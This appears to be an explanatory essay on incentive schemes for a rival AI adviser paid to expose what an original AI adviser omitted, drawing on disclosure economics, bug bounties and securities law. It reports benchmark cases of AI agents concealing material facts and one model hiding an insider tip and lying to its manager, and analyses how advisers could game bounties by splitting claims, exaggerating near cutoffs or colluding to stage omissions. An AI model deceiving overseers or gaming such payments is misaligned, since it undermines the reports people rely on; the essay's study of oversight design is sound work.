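# How to pay AI advisers for exposing what a rival left out: fixed bounties, materiality thresholds and payment by decision value

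## An adviser who leaves things out, and a rival paid to say so

People who ask an AI system for advice usually know less about the matter than the system does. An AI agent may read thousands of pages of test logs, contracts and email, and then recommend a plan in a single page. Anyone who relies on that page also relies on the system's choice of what to include.

The overseer, meaning the person or system that makes the decision, first takes advice from one AI system, the original adviser. To guard against a bad choice, she can then pay a second system, the rival adviser, to reveal omissions, meaning relevant evidence that the original adviser had and did not disclose. Governments similarly reward whistleblowers, and software companies pay strangers who find security bugs. Direct experiments with AI advisers appear to be scarce, so most guidance on setting the payment comes from economic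 theory and those older practices.

Setting the rival's payment is the hard part. Some omitted facts would change the decision and others are clutter. If the rival earns the same for both, it will report a lot of clutter, but paying according to importance requires somebody to measure how much each fact would affect the decision.

### True statements, misleading selection

An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller who says that a one-ounce diamond weighs at least half an ounce. The statement is true, but a trusting buyer will give too little thought to how odd it is. Economists call it selective disclosure when a speaker tells the truth but chooses which part of it to tell.

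Evidence is hard if an adviser can withhold it but cannot fake it, because the overseer can check it once she sees it. When the evidence is hard, the main worry is selective disclosure. A test log with a traceable origin and a signed contract are both hard evidence. Grossman's contrasting case is a doctor who announces that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague for anyone to verify. An AI adviser's remark that the risks "seem manageable" is too vague to verify for the same reason.

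AI agents do leave things out, although on present evidence they more often state falsehoods. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday office and shopping tasks in simulated applications, put them under various pressures, and compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done. They counted a report as concealment when the model left out a material fact it knew while implying that the report was complete. The judge was a language model, so the rates deserve some caution. For most models, falsehood was more common than concealment. Concealment made up a larger share for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it outnumbered falsehood in the few deceptive reports from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports among the runs the judge could decide. Omissions may be easier to miss than lies because they don't contradict anything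 in the record. These agents were also reporting on their own work, which is somewhat different from advising on someone else's choice.

An adviser that leaves something out may also lie when asked about it. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a simulated trading case in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, buys shares on an insider tip and then writes to its manager. In its private reasoning the model decides to omit the tip, and its report mentions only public market data. When the manager asks about prior knowledge, the model falsely replies that its decisions rested solely on public data. An overseer can only ask that question, though, if she suspects that something was left out.

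Whether an omission is deceptive depends partly on what the original adviser knew. Under the judging rules of *DecepEval* (2026), another benchmark for deception in AI agents, a coding agent that fails a hidden test has not deceived anyone unless it had seen signs of the problem. Omitting a failure counts as deception if the failure was material, the agent observed it, its instructions required it to report such failures, and the omission could mislead the reader about the code. A rival who wants payment for exposing an omission must therefore show that the omitted evidence is real and relevant, and that the original adviser had it.

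### Why silence ought to give the adviser away

One might think the overseer needs no rival, only a suspicious mind. There is a well-known argument to that effect.

In Grossman's example, a buyer can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and she knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or make any true statement. If he says there are at least six, she infers that there are exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she infers by the same reasoning that the box is empty, so a seller with any apples does better by giving the number. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best news speaks first, then the one with the next best has to speak to avoid being mistaken for one with worse news, and so on until only the seller with the worst news stays silent.

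Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. The salesman can always show everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as full disclosure would. But if the buyer is rational and understands his strategy, her estimates must average out to the true average quality across all the data he might hold. If partial reports sometimes left her estimate higher than full disclosure would, and never lower, that average would be too high. So her estimate is always the one full disclosure would give, and she ends up knowing everything that bears on her purchase. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism".

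If the argument held for AI advice, the rival would be unnecessary. The overseer would assume the worst about anything the report left out, so an adviser trying to get its plan approved would leave nothing out.

That result requires strong assumptions. Milgrom noted that his buyer can in effect verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know". He also looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the items the salesman holds, and found an equilibrium (a settled pattern that neither side gains by leaving) in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that everything unseen is no better than the worst item she saw, but she never learns what the unseen items were. An overseer who asks for a one-page summary is in much the same position.

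Unravelling also needs a decision that responds to small changes in belief. In Grossman's case one more apple always raises the price a little. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies buyers who choose among a few fixed options, as someone does when approving or rejecting a plan. In one of its examples, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the buyer takes the expensive bundle if she expects quality of at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from the bundle. A seller whose quality is 0.5 or higher can choose to prove only that it is at least 0.5. The average over that range is 0.75, so she buys the bundle. A seller with quality of 0.55 therefore makes the sale, and better sellers have no reason to prove more because they make the sale anyway. Full disclosure remains a possible outcome in such games, but the buyer can no longer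 count on it.

### When the adviser may have nothing to show

The more damaging exception for AI advice goes back to Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it would not hurt the business. The explanation that later economists took up is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

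Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, set the mechanism out in a compact form. An informed adviser either shows its evidence or feigns ignorance, and an uninformed adviser cannot prove that it is uninformed. After silence, the decision maker's belief is a weighted average:

belief after silence = P(ignorant, given silence) × prior belief + P(concealing, given silence) × average belief if she saw the concealed evidence

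Suppose a buyer thinks a boat's hull is sound with probability 0.70 and will buy if the probability is above 0.50. The seller may have had the hull surveyed. A clean survey would raise her estimate to 0.90, and a bad one would lower it to 0.30. One survey in three comes out bad. Sellers show clean surveys and don't mention bad ones.

If the buyer knows that every seller has a survey, she takes silence to mean a bad one, lowers her estimate that the hull is sound to 0.30, and walks away. This is an example of unravelling. Now suppose only half of sellers have a survey. Of every six sellers, three have no survey and stay silent, two show a clean result, and one hides a bad result. Three of the four silent sellers are silent because they have no survey, so her estimate after silence is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. She buys, even if the seller is hiding a bad survey that would have lowered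 her estimate to 0.30.

Too much suspicion can also lead her to the wrong decision. If nine sellers in ten have a survey, the estimate after silence drops to 0.40 and she refuses every silent seller. That includes the one in ten who never had a survey, whose boat she would have been right to buy. She switches from buying to refusing when the share of sellers with a survey reaches three in four.

AI advisers seem to fit this exception well. An overseer who receives a favourable report often cannot tell whether the system searched for contrary evidence or found any. An adviser that discloses two awkward facts still has not shown that there is no third. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) likewise concludes, from a series of models, that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

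A complete log of what the agent opened and ran would reduce the doubt. Zhang and colleagues' auditor depends on such a log and uses it to determine when the model learned something. The result of code run in one turn counts as known from the next turn on. Somebody still has to read the log and notice what the report left out, and an overseer might reasonably pay a rival to do this. When the rival finds a hidden item, the overseer can act on it without treating every silent adviser as guilty.

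### Paying for the exposure, or for the verdict

Paying a second AI system to contest the first resembles debate, a method of overseeing AI that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was how confident the judge was expected to be in that debater's side at the end of the debate.

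In a debate, payment depends on the verdict. A debater assigned to argue for rejection earns more whenever the judge leans towards rejection, whether because of a damning document or a clever turn of phrase. It has as much reason to hide a favourable test result as its opponent has to hide a bad one, and the method relies on each to find what the other hid. A rival on a bounty has no side to defend. The overseer pays it for evidence that the original adviser left out, and eloquence alone earns it nothing. However, it has an incentive to make its finds look numerous or important, depending on which the overseer pays for.

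There are three simple ways to pay:

- Fixed bounty: the rival receives the same sum for every exposure the overseer accepts.
- Materiality threshold: the rival receives a set sum if the omission is at least as important as some cutoff, and nothing if it falls below.
- Payment by decision value: the rival receives a fixed share of the evidence's decision value, which is the expected gain from choosing with the evidence rather than without it.

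### One plan, three missing items

A small example shows how the three payment rules differ. An overseer must approve or reject a plan, such as a company's move to a new payments system. Approving yields +100 if the plan is sound and −100 if it is flawed. Rejecting yields 0 either way. So she should approve whenever she thinks the plan is more likely to be sound than flawed.

After reading the original adviser's report, the overseer puts the probability that the plan is sound at 0.80. The adviser has left out three items of hard evidence: a complaint about slow transfers during the trial (item a), a failed load test (item b) and an open fault in the backup software (item c). Item b is three times as likely to turn up if the plan is flawed as if it is sound, so seeing it multiplies the odds of a flaw by 3. Item a multiplies them by 1.5 and item c by 2. The items are independent given the truth,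 meaning that once someone knows whether the plan is sound, finding one item doesn't change the probability of finding the others. The overseer can therefore multiply the odds by the factor for each item she sees.

If the probability that the plan is sound is 0.80, the odds of a flaw are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Item b raises those odds to 0.75, so the probability that the plan is sound falls to 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.571. The other cases work the same way.

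| Items the overseer sees | Odds of a flaw | Probability sound | Expected payoff from approving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.800 | +60.0 | approve |
| a | 0.375 | 0.727 | +45.5 | approve |
| b | 0.75 | 0.571 | +14.3 | approve |
| c | 0.50 | 0.667 | +33.3 | approve |
| a and c | 0.75 | 0.571 | +14.3 | approve |
| a and b | 1.125 | 0.471 | −5.9 | reject |
| b and c | 1.50 | 0.400 | −20.0 | reject |
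| a, b and c | 2.25 | 0.308 | −38.5 | reject |

No single item changes what the overseer should do. Items b and c together lower soundness to 0.40, which reverses the decision, and all three lower it to 0.308. Items a and b together also reverse it, but only narrowly. The original adviser could disclose a and c, appear frank, and still keep its approval by hiding b.

The 0.80 in the example already includes any discount the overseer applies for the adviser's silence, and the multipliers apply to that figure. In practice, discovering that the adviser had withheld a failed load test would also make her wonder what else it had withheld. The table leaves out that suspicion, which is an important simplification.

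A rival that finds all three items can report them separately or together, now or later, and its pay for doing so will differ under the three schedules. The choice between schedules depends on what the rival looks for, how it packages and times its claims, what the overseer has to measure before she can pay, and how the original adviser responds once it expects a rival to go through its records. The adviser might disclose more, but Kartik and colleagues find that a second informed party can also make the first one disclose less.

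## A fixed bounty for each exposed omission

Suppose the overseer announces a fixed bounty of 10. The rival then earns 10 for exposing the complaint about slow transfers (item a) and another 10 for exposing the failed load test (item b), provided the overseer accepts that each is real and relevant and that the original adviser withheld it.

She also has to decide what counts as one omission. She could count documents, separate facts or underlying problems, and her choice considerably affects the bill. For now, one omission means one finding, such as a test result or a complaint, however many documents mention it.

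The scheme is attractive because it leaves the overseer little to work out. If she has a log of what the original adviser opened, she can check whether the failed test is in the log and whether the report mentions it. To judge relevance, she only has to decide whether the item would move her estimate at all. She doesn't need to know the multipliers or put figures on the payoffs. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, a security company's account of eight years of paying outsiders for bug reports, describes disagreements between the company and its researchers over severity, among other things. A flat payment gives them no reason to argue over severity, though they can still argue about whether a bug is real and in scope.

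### Cheap items first

Suppose the bounty is 10, and finding item a costs the rival 1, item b costs 12, and item c (the open fault in the backup software) costs 4. The rival would make 9 on item a and 6 on item c but lose 2 on item b, so it fetches a and c and leaves b. The overseer pays 20, lowers her probability that the plan is sound from 0.80 to 0.571, and approves the plan.

She has paid for two true and relevant facts that did not change her choice. If she had also known item b, she would have rejected the plan and avoided an expected loss of 38.5.

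The search costs can be averages, since a rival seldom knows in advance where an item is or whether it exists. If a search costs 3 and finds something like item b one time in four, each such find costs 12 on average.

Raising the bounty to 13 would get the rival to fetch item b, but the overseer would also pay 13 for each of the other two items. The total is 39, slightly more than the 38.5 she saves by rejecting the plan, if payments and payoffs are in the same units. A bounty just above 12 would leave her slightly ahead, but she would need to know the rival's costs rather precisely to set it. She would also pay the same bounty for any other trivial omissions in the records. A larger bounty also makes it more profitable for two colluding advisers to stage omissions, with one leaving out what the other then "discovers".

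If the rival's effort is limited, a larger bounty may not help. Suppose the rival can spend 12 units of effort and the records contain a dozen items as easy to find as item a. At a bounty of 20, the dozen easy items earn it 240 and item b earns it 20. Doubling the bounty doubles both figures, so the rival still spends its effort on the easy items.

Bug bounties provide some evidence of this behaviour. Sophos reports that some hunters prefer high-volume, "low-hanging fruit", even though it pays more for serious flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's July 2024 increase in rewards, which was up to 200% for the highest-impact bugs. Google received more high-value bugs afterwards. Some came from a few highly productive newcomers, but researchers already in the programme also turned to more valuable targets. They could have looked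 for such bugs before, so the change in relative pay seems to have affected where they looked. The evidence for a rise in the total number of bugs was weaker, and the study could not rule out other causes. A fixed bounty offers no extra pay for important finds.

The problem shrinks as search gets cheaper. If item b cost 2 to find instead of 12, the rival would expose all three items for a bounty of 10 each, and the overseer would reject the plan. AI systems can read records quickly, so a fixed bounty may suit an AI rival better than a human one, at least where a thorough search is feasible.

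### One finding, several claims

A fixed bounty also rewards a rival for splitting one omission into several claims. Suppose the log of the failed load test shows failures at three levels of traffic. The rival earns 10 for reporting the test as one claim but 30 for reporting each failure separately, and all three claims concern real, relevant evidence that the original adviser withheld. The overseer learns no more from the three claims than from the one. If each failure multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 1.44, the three together multiply them by 3, as the single claim would.

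If she counts documents, splitting is even easier. The rival can submit the log, the email that forwarded it and the ticket an engineer opened the next day, even though the email and the ticket may add nothing once she has read the log.

Splitting item b into two claims can even make it worth finding, since the two payments of 10 exceed its cost of 12. But the second payment depends on how easily the test log can be split, not on how much the test matters, and a long file of minor complaints would be even easier to split.

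The overseer could instead pay once for each underlying problem. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's reviewers similarly mark bugs as duplicates when they trace them to the same cause. Paying this way stops the crudest splitting, but someone has to decide what counts as one problem. Sophos reports an example from Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, who has seen hackers find a single way around an authorisation check and then use AI to repeat it across many parts of a customer's systems. Whether that counts as one flaw or many probably depends on how many separate repairs the customer has to make.

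Paying by cause also gives a rival less reason to keep looking. In a variant of the example, the slow transfers and the failed load test might both come from an undersized database. A rival that had already collected 10 for exposing the complaint would earn nothing more for exposing the test, so it would stop at the weaker evidence. To prevent this, the overseer would have to pay for stronger proof of a known problem, which would require her to judge importance after all.

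### A formal case for flat rewards

*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for flat rewards. It models a buyer who pays an expert to look for evidence. One of two states, which we can call "sound" and "flawed", is true, and the buyer wants to choose the action that fits. He loses 1 if he chooses wrongly. The expert starts with a private estimate of how likely each state is and reports it, truthfully or not. She then secretly chooses which state to look for proof of and how hard to look.

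Her effort, q, runs from 0 to 1 and costs her kq²/2, so a higher k makes search more costly. If she looks for proof that the plan is sound, she finds it with probability q times the probability that the plan is sound. The same rule applies to proof of a flaw, using the probability that the plan is flawed. Any proof is hard evidence and conclusive. She cares only about her pay minus the cost of her effort.

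Tailoring the reward to the expert's report would give her a reason to lie. If the buyer could see her true estimate, he would pay her to look for proof of the state she thinks less likely, because that proof would overturn the choice he was going to make. But he sees only what she reports. Suppose k = 0.10 and the expert is 90% sure that the plan is sound. If she reported this honestly, the contract would offer her 0.5 for proof of a flaw, which she would probably never find, and her expected profit would be about 0.01. If she pretended to be 90% sure of a flaw, the contract would offer her 0.5 for proof of soundness, and her expected profit would be 0.40.

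Tailoring the reward also fails among experts who are looking for the same state. A large reward is worth most to those who think they will probably find proof, so to keep everyone honest the buyer must offer them at least as much as he offers the doubters. He would rather offer the doubters more, because proof of an unlikely state is more useful to him. Zou shows that the buyer does best by offering them all the same reward. He pays a fixed sum for proof and nothing for silence, whatever the expert reported, but he still uses her report when he makes his decision.

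When k is below about 0.10, the buyer does best to pay equally for both kinds of proof. Each expert then looks for proof of the state she already thinks more likely. A modest reward is enough to make her search thoroughly, and a thorough search is informative even if it finds nothing. At k = 0.10 the reward is about 0.16, and an expert who thinks the plan 80% likely to be sound will search at full effort for proof of soundness. Full effort always finds proof if the plan is sound, so if she finds none, the buyer knows that the plan is flawed.

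Above that level of k, he does better to reward only one kind of proof, even though he cares equally about both states. Experts who lean towards the unrewarded state can then earn money only by finding proof that they are wrong. At the switching point, the reward rises from about 0.161 to 0.185, but the probability that he pays it falls from 0.734 to 0.449, so his expected payment drops from about 0.118 to 0.083. In return, he accepts somewhat worse decisions.

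When k passes about 0.28, the best reward drops sharply, experts search less hard, and the buyer learns less from an expert's silence. In one of Zou's illustrations, any expert who assigns the rewarded state a probability above about 0.525 still searches and gets paid for proof, but the buyer would take the same action whether or not she found it. The buyer accepts this because the same reward brings useful discoveries from other experts.

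An adviser that wants its plan approved will mostly hide bad news, so a bounty on its omissions works rather like Zou's one-sided reward. A rival that privately thinks the plan is sound still has to look for signs of a flaw to earn anything. This helps the overseer, who was going to approve the plan.

However, the model leaves out much of her problem. Zou's expert works alone, so there is no original adviser who chooses what to hide or changes its behaviour because of the bounty. The expert also has no stake in the decision. Zou leaves experts who care about the outcome to later work, since they would have their own reasons to pursue some findings and conceal others.

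Every proof in the model settles the question, so equal rewards there mean equal pay for equally strong evidence. The model contains nothing like item a, which is true and relevant but too weak to change the decision, and it has no way to split a proof into several claims. It gives good support for paying for evidence and ignoring what the rival says it believes, but much less for paying as much for a complaint as for a failed load test.

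### When claims become cheap

Zou's buyer can also check a proof at no cost, but in practice checking may be the overseer's largest expense. If filing a claim costs the rival 0.01 and an accepted claim earns 10, the rival profits on average from filing any claim with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of acceptance. If each check costs the overseer 1, she could spend about 1,000 on checking claims near that threshold for each one she accepts.

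Software projects ran into this problem when AI made bug reports easy to write. Through 2025, the bug bounty for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, attracted more and more junk reports, many of them AI-written. At the end of January 2026, the project announced that it was ending the rewards. In February, Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that the inflow had "dried out substantially". He was not sure why. The project had also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, which might have put some people off.

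In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that by April junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The team confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, as good a rate as in 2024, before the AI junk. Soon curl was receiving more than one report a day, and it refused all reports in July so that the maintainers could rest. By the time it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, by Stenberg's count, it had gone almost the whole year without offering money.

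So ending the rewards may have got rid of the junk reports, but it did not reduce the work for long. Better AI tools probably explain much of both changes. Google's experience suggests that money attracts bad claims. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the company blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google received mostly invalid reports while it was paying for them, and curl received mostly good ones without paying, but the two programmes differ in too many other ways to show that payment made the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* explains that Google still accepted some reports during the pause, including those about its software supply chain.

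Many of the reports that now take up the time of curl's maintainers are true but unimportant. Stenberg's team reviewed 45 findings from an AI scanner, confirming five as vulnerabilities and classing 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se. Only four were not real problems. By the autumn, Stenberg was complaining on daniel.haxx.se about AI-found flaws that depended on combinations of settings nobody was likely to use. From 26 October the project required reporters to file low- and medium-severity problems in public, partly in the hope that outsiders would share the work. An overseer who offered 10 for every real, relevant omission could expect many claims that were also true but unimportant.

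None of these programmes was a pure fixed bounty, because they usually grade payment by severity. Curl's rewards seem to have been flat within a grade, since its list of published flaws shows three medium-severity bugs that each earned 2,540 US dollars. The cases are better evidence about how much work it takes to check claims that are easy to make than about how searchers behave when every find earns the same amount. They also involve people, some of whom will report a bug for the credit alone. An AI rival built to collect bounties may respond more strongly to the money.

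### Deposits, caps and bans

A deposit discourages guessing. Suppose the rival earns a bounty B when the overseer accepts a claim and loses a deposit D when she rejects it. Ignoring the small cost of filing, a claim is worth filing only if its chance of acceptance is above D / (B + D). With a bounty of 10, that chance must be above 1/6 if the deposit is 2, and above 1/2 if the deposit is 10.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes several versions of this that platforms have tried. Cantina takes a deposit on each submission, which it keeps if the report is spam and refunds if the report is rejected but was made in good faith. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk.

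These rules also discourage honest searchers. Oyama and colleagues' model treats all such rules as a participation cost that falls on researchers but not on attackers, who never file reports. In the main calculation, raising this cost cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports were free, this increase would raise the company's total costs from 13.1 to 14.3, because attackers would reach more of the bugs before anyone reported them. The rules save the company money only when the model's measure of the checking burden exceeds a threshold slightly above 0.20. That measure has no real-world unit, so a company cannot easily tell whether its own burden exceeds the threshold.

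At the parameter values used in the model, a company that could also adjust its bounty never gained from the rules, because it could reduce the number of claims by paying less. An overseer who sets both the bounty and the deposit could do the same. But the model treats a deposit that only bad claims forfeit like any other cost of taking part. A refundable deposit should fall mostly on guessers, so I think the model understates the value of that rule.

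Demanding more proof also has a drawback, because valid reports can go unpaid. Oyama and colleagues mention that GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and earned nothing because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack. A rival adviser could also go unpaid if the overseer demanded proof that the original adviser had read a document, and the logs recorded only that it had opened the folder.

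Reducing the work of checking claims may help more than penalties do. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend on a report that turned out to be entirely fabricated, and the company now recommends that programmes test each claim automatically before a person reads it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) likewise expects programmes to pay for well-documented, validated reports as AI makes suspicions easy to generate. Advice may be easier to check than software, because a program can confirm that an item appears in the adviser's log and is missing from its report. Deciding whether the item is relevant will usually still require judgement.

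None of this gives the rival more reason to look for item b. Item a is real and easy to prove, so the rival gets its deposit back and collects its 10. If the overseer allows only one claim per plan, the rival will submit item a because it is the cheapest to find. A deposit can even make item b less attractive. Suppose the rival is certain to prove that the original adviser had item a, but has only a 60% chance of proving the same for item b. Without a deposit, a claim for item b is worth 6 on average, before the cost of finding it. With a deposit of 10, it is worth 2, while a claim for item a is still worth 10.

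## Paying only above a materiality threshold

A fixed bounty pays as much for a complaint about slow transfers as for a failed load test. One obvious fix is a materiality threshold, which limits the bounty to claims that reach a set level of importance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, similarly pays whistleblowers only in cases that bring more than one million dollars in sanctions.

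The overseer has to define "important enough". People easily confuse three tests:

- Belief test: does the evidence move her probability by at least a set amount?
- Decision test: would the evidence change what she does?
- Reasonable-person test: would a sensible person facing this decision want to know it?

The failed load test (item b) lowers the overseer's probability that the plan is sound from 0.80 to 0.571. This shift of 0.229 passes a belief test with a cutoff of 0.15. The item fails the decision test because she still approves the plan at 0.571. It surely passes the reasonable-person test, since anyone choosing a payments system would want to know that it had failed under load.

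If she sees the complaint (item a) first, it moves her by only 0.073, and she still approves. But if she already knows about the load test, the complaint takes her from 0.571 to 0.471, and she rejects the plan. Under the decision test, the complaint would then earn the bounty and the load test nothing.

### How securities law draws the line

American courts have long applied the reasonable-person test to shareholder votes, because companies may not leave material facts out of what they tell shareholders before a vote. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important in deciding how to vote. Nobody has to prove that the fact would have changed the vote. A lower court had counted any fact a shareholder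 "might" consider important, and the Supreme Court thought this set the bar too low.

One omission in that case was a textbook example of selective disclosure. TSC's shareholders received a document recommending a takeover, which cited an investment bank's favourable opinion and a "substantial premium" over the market price. The document left out a later letter in which the bank valued part of the payment, warrants to buy shares in the acquiring company, at about $3.50 each, against a market price of $5.25. The lower court calculated that using the bank's figure cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The companies answered that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that the premium over the earlier price was still 14%. The Supreme Court left the matter for trial. The letter's importance depended heavily on which share price was used as the starting point,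 and an overseer who measures belief shifts also has to choose a starting point.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered when uncertain events are material in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had three times denied being in merger talks. Because talks may fail, the Court weighed the probability of a merger against its magnitude for the company. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a 10% chance of losing 200 counts the same as a certain loss of 20. The company wanted a fixed rule that talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court replied that any rule based on a single fact must cover too much or too little. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* describes a 2011 case in which the Court also refused to let a drug maker treat reports of side effects as immaterial merely because they were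 not statistically significant.

Accountants had meanwhile adopted their own numerical cutoff, treating errors of less than 5% as usually immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted the 5% rule only as a first step. A smaller error can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan agreement. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes the complaint that prompted the bulletin. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said that some companies deliberately recorded errors "within a defined percentage ceiling" and then called them immaterial. An original adviser who knew the overseer's cutoff could likewise choose omissions that fall just below it.

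Judges apply these standards after long argument over a single case. An overseer who handles hundreds of claims needs something quicker. The belief test is attractive because she only has to state her probability before and after seeing an item and take the difference.

### What the cutoff saves

A cutoff is meant to spare the overseer trivial claims. The U.S. Supreme Court feared that too low a bar would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Managers would do this for fear of lawsuits and a rival adviser would do it for money, but the reader would have just as much trivia to get through. If the rival knows that item a will earn nothing, it has no reason to file it.

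How much checking time a threshold saves the overseer depends on how well the rival can predict which claims will pass. She has to measure a weak claim before she can refuse to pay for it, so if the rival files everything, she spends as much time checking as before.

A cutoff can also improve what the rival looks for. The search costs are the same as before: 1 for the complaint, 12 for the load test and 4 for the open fault in the backup software (item c). Suppose the overseer pays 10 for each claim that moves her estimate by at least 0.15, given everything she has already seen. The rival does best to find the complaint and the open fault and file them as one claim. Together they move her estimate from 0.80 to 0.571, so the claim passes and the rival makes a profit of 5. The overseer pays half of what the fixed bounty cost her, but she still approves the plan.

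If the bounty is above 11, the rival does better by finding both b (the load test) and c (the backup fault) and filing them in that order. The load test moves her by 0.229 and the backup fault then moves her by 0.171, so both claims pass the cutoff. At a bounty of 12, she pays 24 and rejects the plan. A fixed bounty large enough to get the load test would cost her more than 36, so the cutoff is clearly cheaper in this example.

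### Order and packaging

Now suppose the rival has all three items and only has to decide how to file them. The bounty is 10, and the cutoff is still 0.15, measured against the record so far.

| How the rival files | Shift from each claim | Bounties earned |
|---|---|---|
| c, then a, then b | 0.133, 0.095, 0.264 | 1 |
| a, then c, then b | 0.073, 0.156, 0.264 | 2 |
| b, then a and c together | 0.229, 0.264 | 2 |
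| a, b and c together | 0.492 | 1 |

The overseer learns the same facts each time and ends with the same probability, 0.308. She pays either 10 or 20 for them.

Under a fixed bounty, the rival gains by splitting every item. With a threshold, it gains by combining weak items until they pass, and by splitting strong ones into parts that still pass. It may also gain by waiting to file an item until the record makes it look more important.

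Item c falls short of the cutoff if the rival files it first, but passes if either of the other items is already on the record. The same evidence moves a probability further when the overseer is less sure. Doubling the odds of a flaw lowers her probability that there is no flaw to 0.667 if she starts at 0.80, but to 0.400 if she starts at 0.571. She could remove this effect by requiring each claim to multiply the odds of a flaw by some minimum. With a minimum of 2.5, the load test (3) would pass and the backup fault (2) and the complaint (1.5) would fail, in any order. The rival could still get the backup fault and the complaint past the cutoff by filing them as one claim, because together they multiply the odds by 3.

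To deal with packaging, the SEC staff told companies and auditors to consider each misstatement separately and also the effect of all of them together. This is sensible for deciding whether a company misled its investors, but it works less well for paying by the claim, because a rival that can have its items judged either way will choose whichever pays more.

### Exaggeration near the cutoff

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer measures belief shifts exactly. In practice her estimate will be rough, and the rival will try to influence it. Hard evidence prevents the rival from inventing a failed test, but the rival can still describe the test conditions as closer to real use than they were.

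Suppose the overseer's measurements have a standard error of 0.05, with normally distributed errors. An item with a true shift of 0.133 could easily be measured at 0.09 or 0.18. Suppose also that the rival can add 0.03 to the measured shift by exaggerating. The bounty is 10, the cutoff is 0.15, and she judges each item as if the rival had filed it first.

| Item | True shift | Chance of payment if honest | Chance of payment if overstated by 0.03 | Expected gain from overstating |
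|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.073 | 6.1% | 17.2% | 1.1 |
| c | 0.133 | 36.9% | 60.5% | 2.4 |
| b | 0.229 | 94.2% | 98.5% | 0.4 |

An adviser gains most by exaggerating item c, which lies just under the cutoff. The load test will probably clear the cutoff without exaggeration, and the complaint will probably fall short even if exaggerated.

The general rule follows from the expected payment. Write B for the bounty, T for the cutoff, m for the true shift and e for the overstatement. The claim passes if the measurement error is at least T − m − e, so

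expected payment = B × P(error ≥ T − m − e)

If e rises slightly, the probability rises by that small amount times the density of the error at T − m − e, meaning the height of the bell curve at that point. Therefore

incentive to exaggerate = B × density of the error at (T − m − e)

The curve is highest at zero, so the incentive to overstate is strongest for claims exactly at the cutoff. With these numbers, each extra 0.01 of overstatement at the cutoff is worth about 0.80. Doubling the bounty doubles the incentive for every claim.

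Better measurement reduces the gain from overstating only for items some distance from the cutoff. If the overseer halved her standard error to 0.025, overstating by 0.03 would gain the adviser about 0.3 on the complaint and almost nothing on the load test. On the backup fault, the gain would rise from 2.4 to 4.5, because the error curve becomes taller as it narrows.

The rival can also exploit the noise without exaggerating, by refiling an honest claim. Such a claim for item c passes 37% of the time. If the rival could reword and refile it, with an independent measurement error each time, at least one of three attempts would pass 75% of the time. The overseer should therefore measure each item only once or average all her measurements of it.

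### Evidence from profits and sales quotas

If people respond to cutoffs in this way, their results should bunch just above the cutoff. The best-known evidence comes from company accounts. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They also found unusually few small falls in profit and unusually many small rises, and concluded that companies were adjusting their figures to avoid reporting losses or falls in profit.

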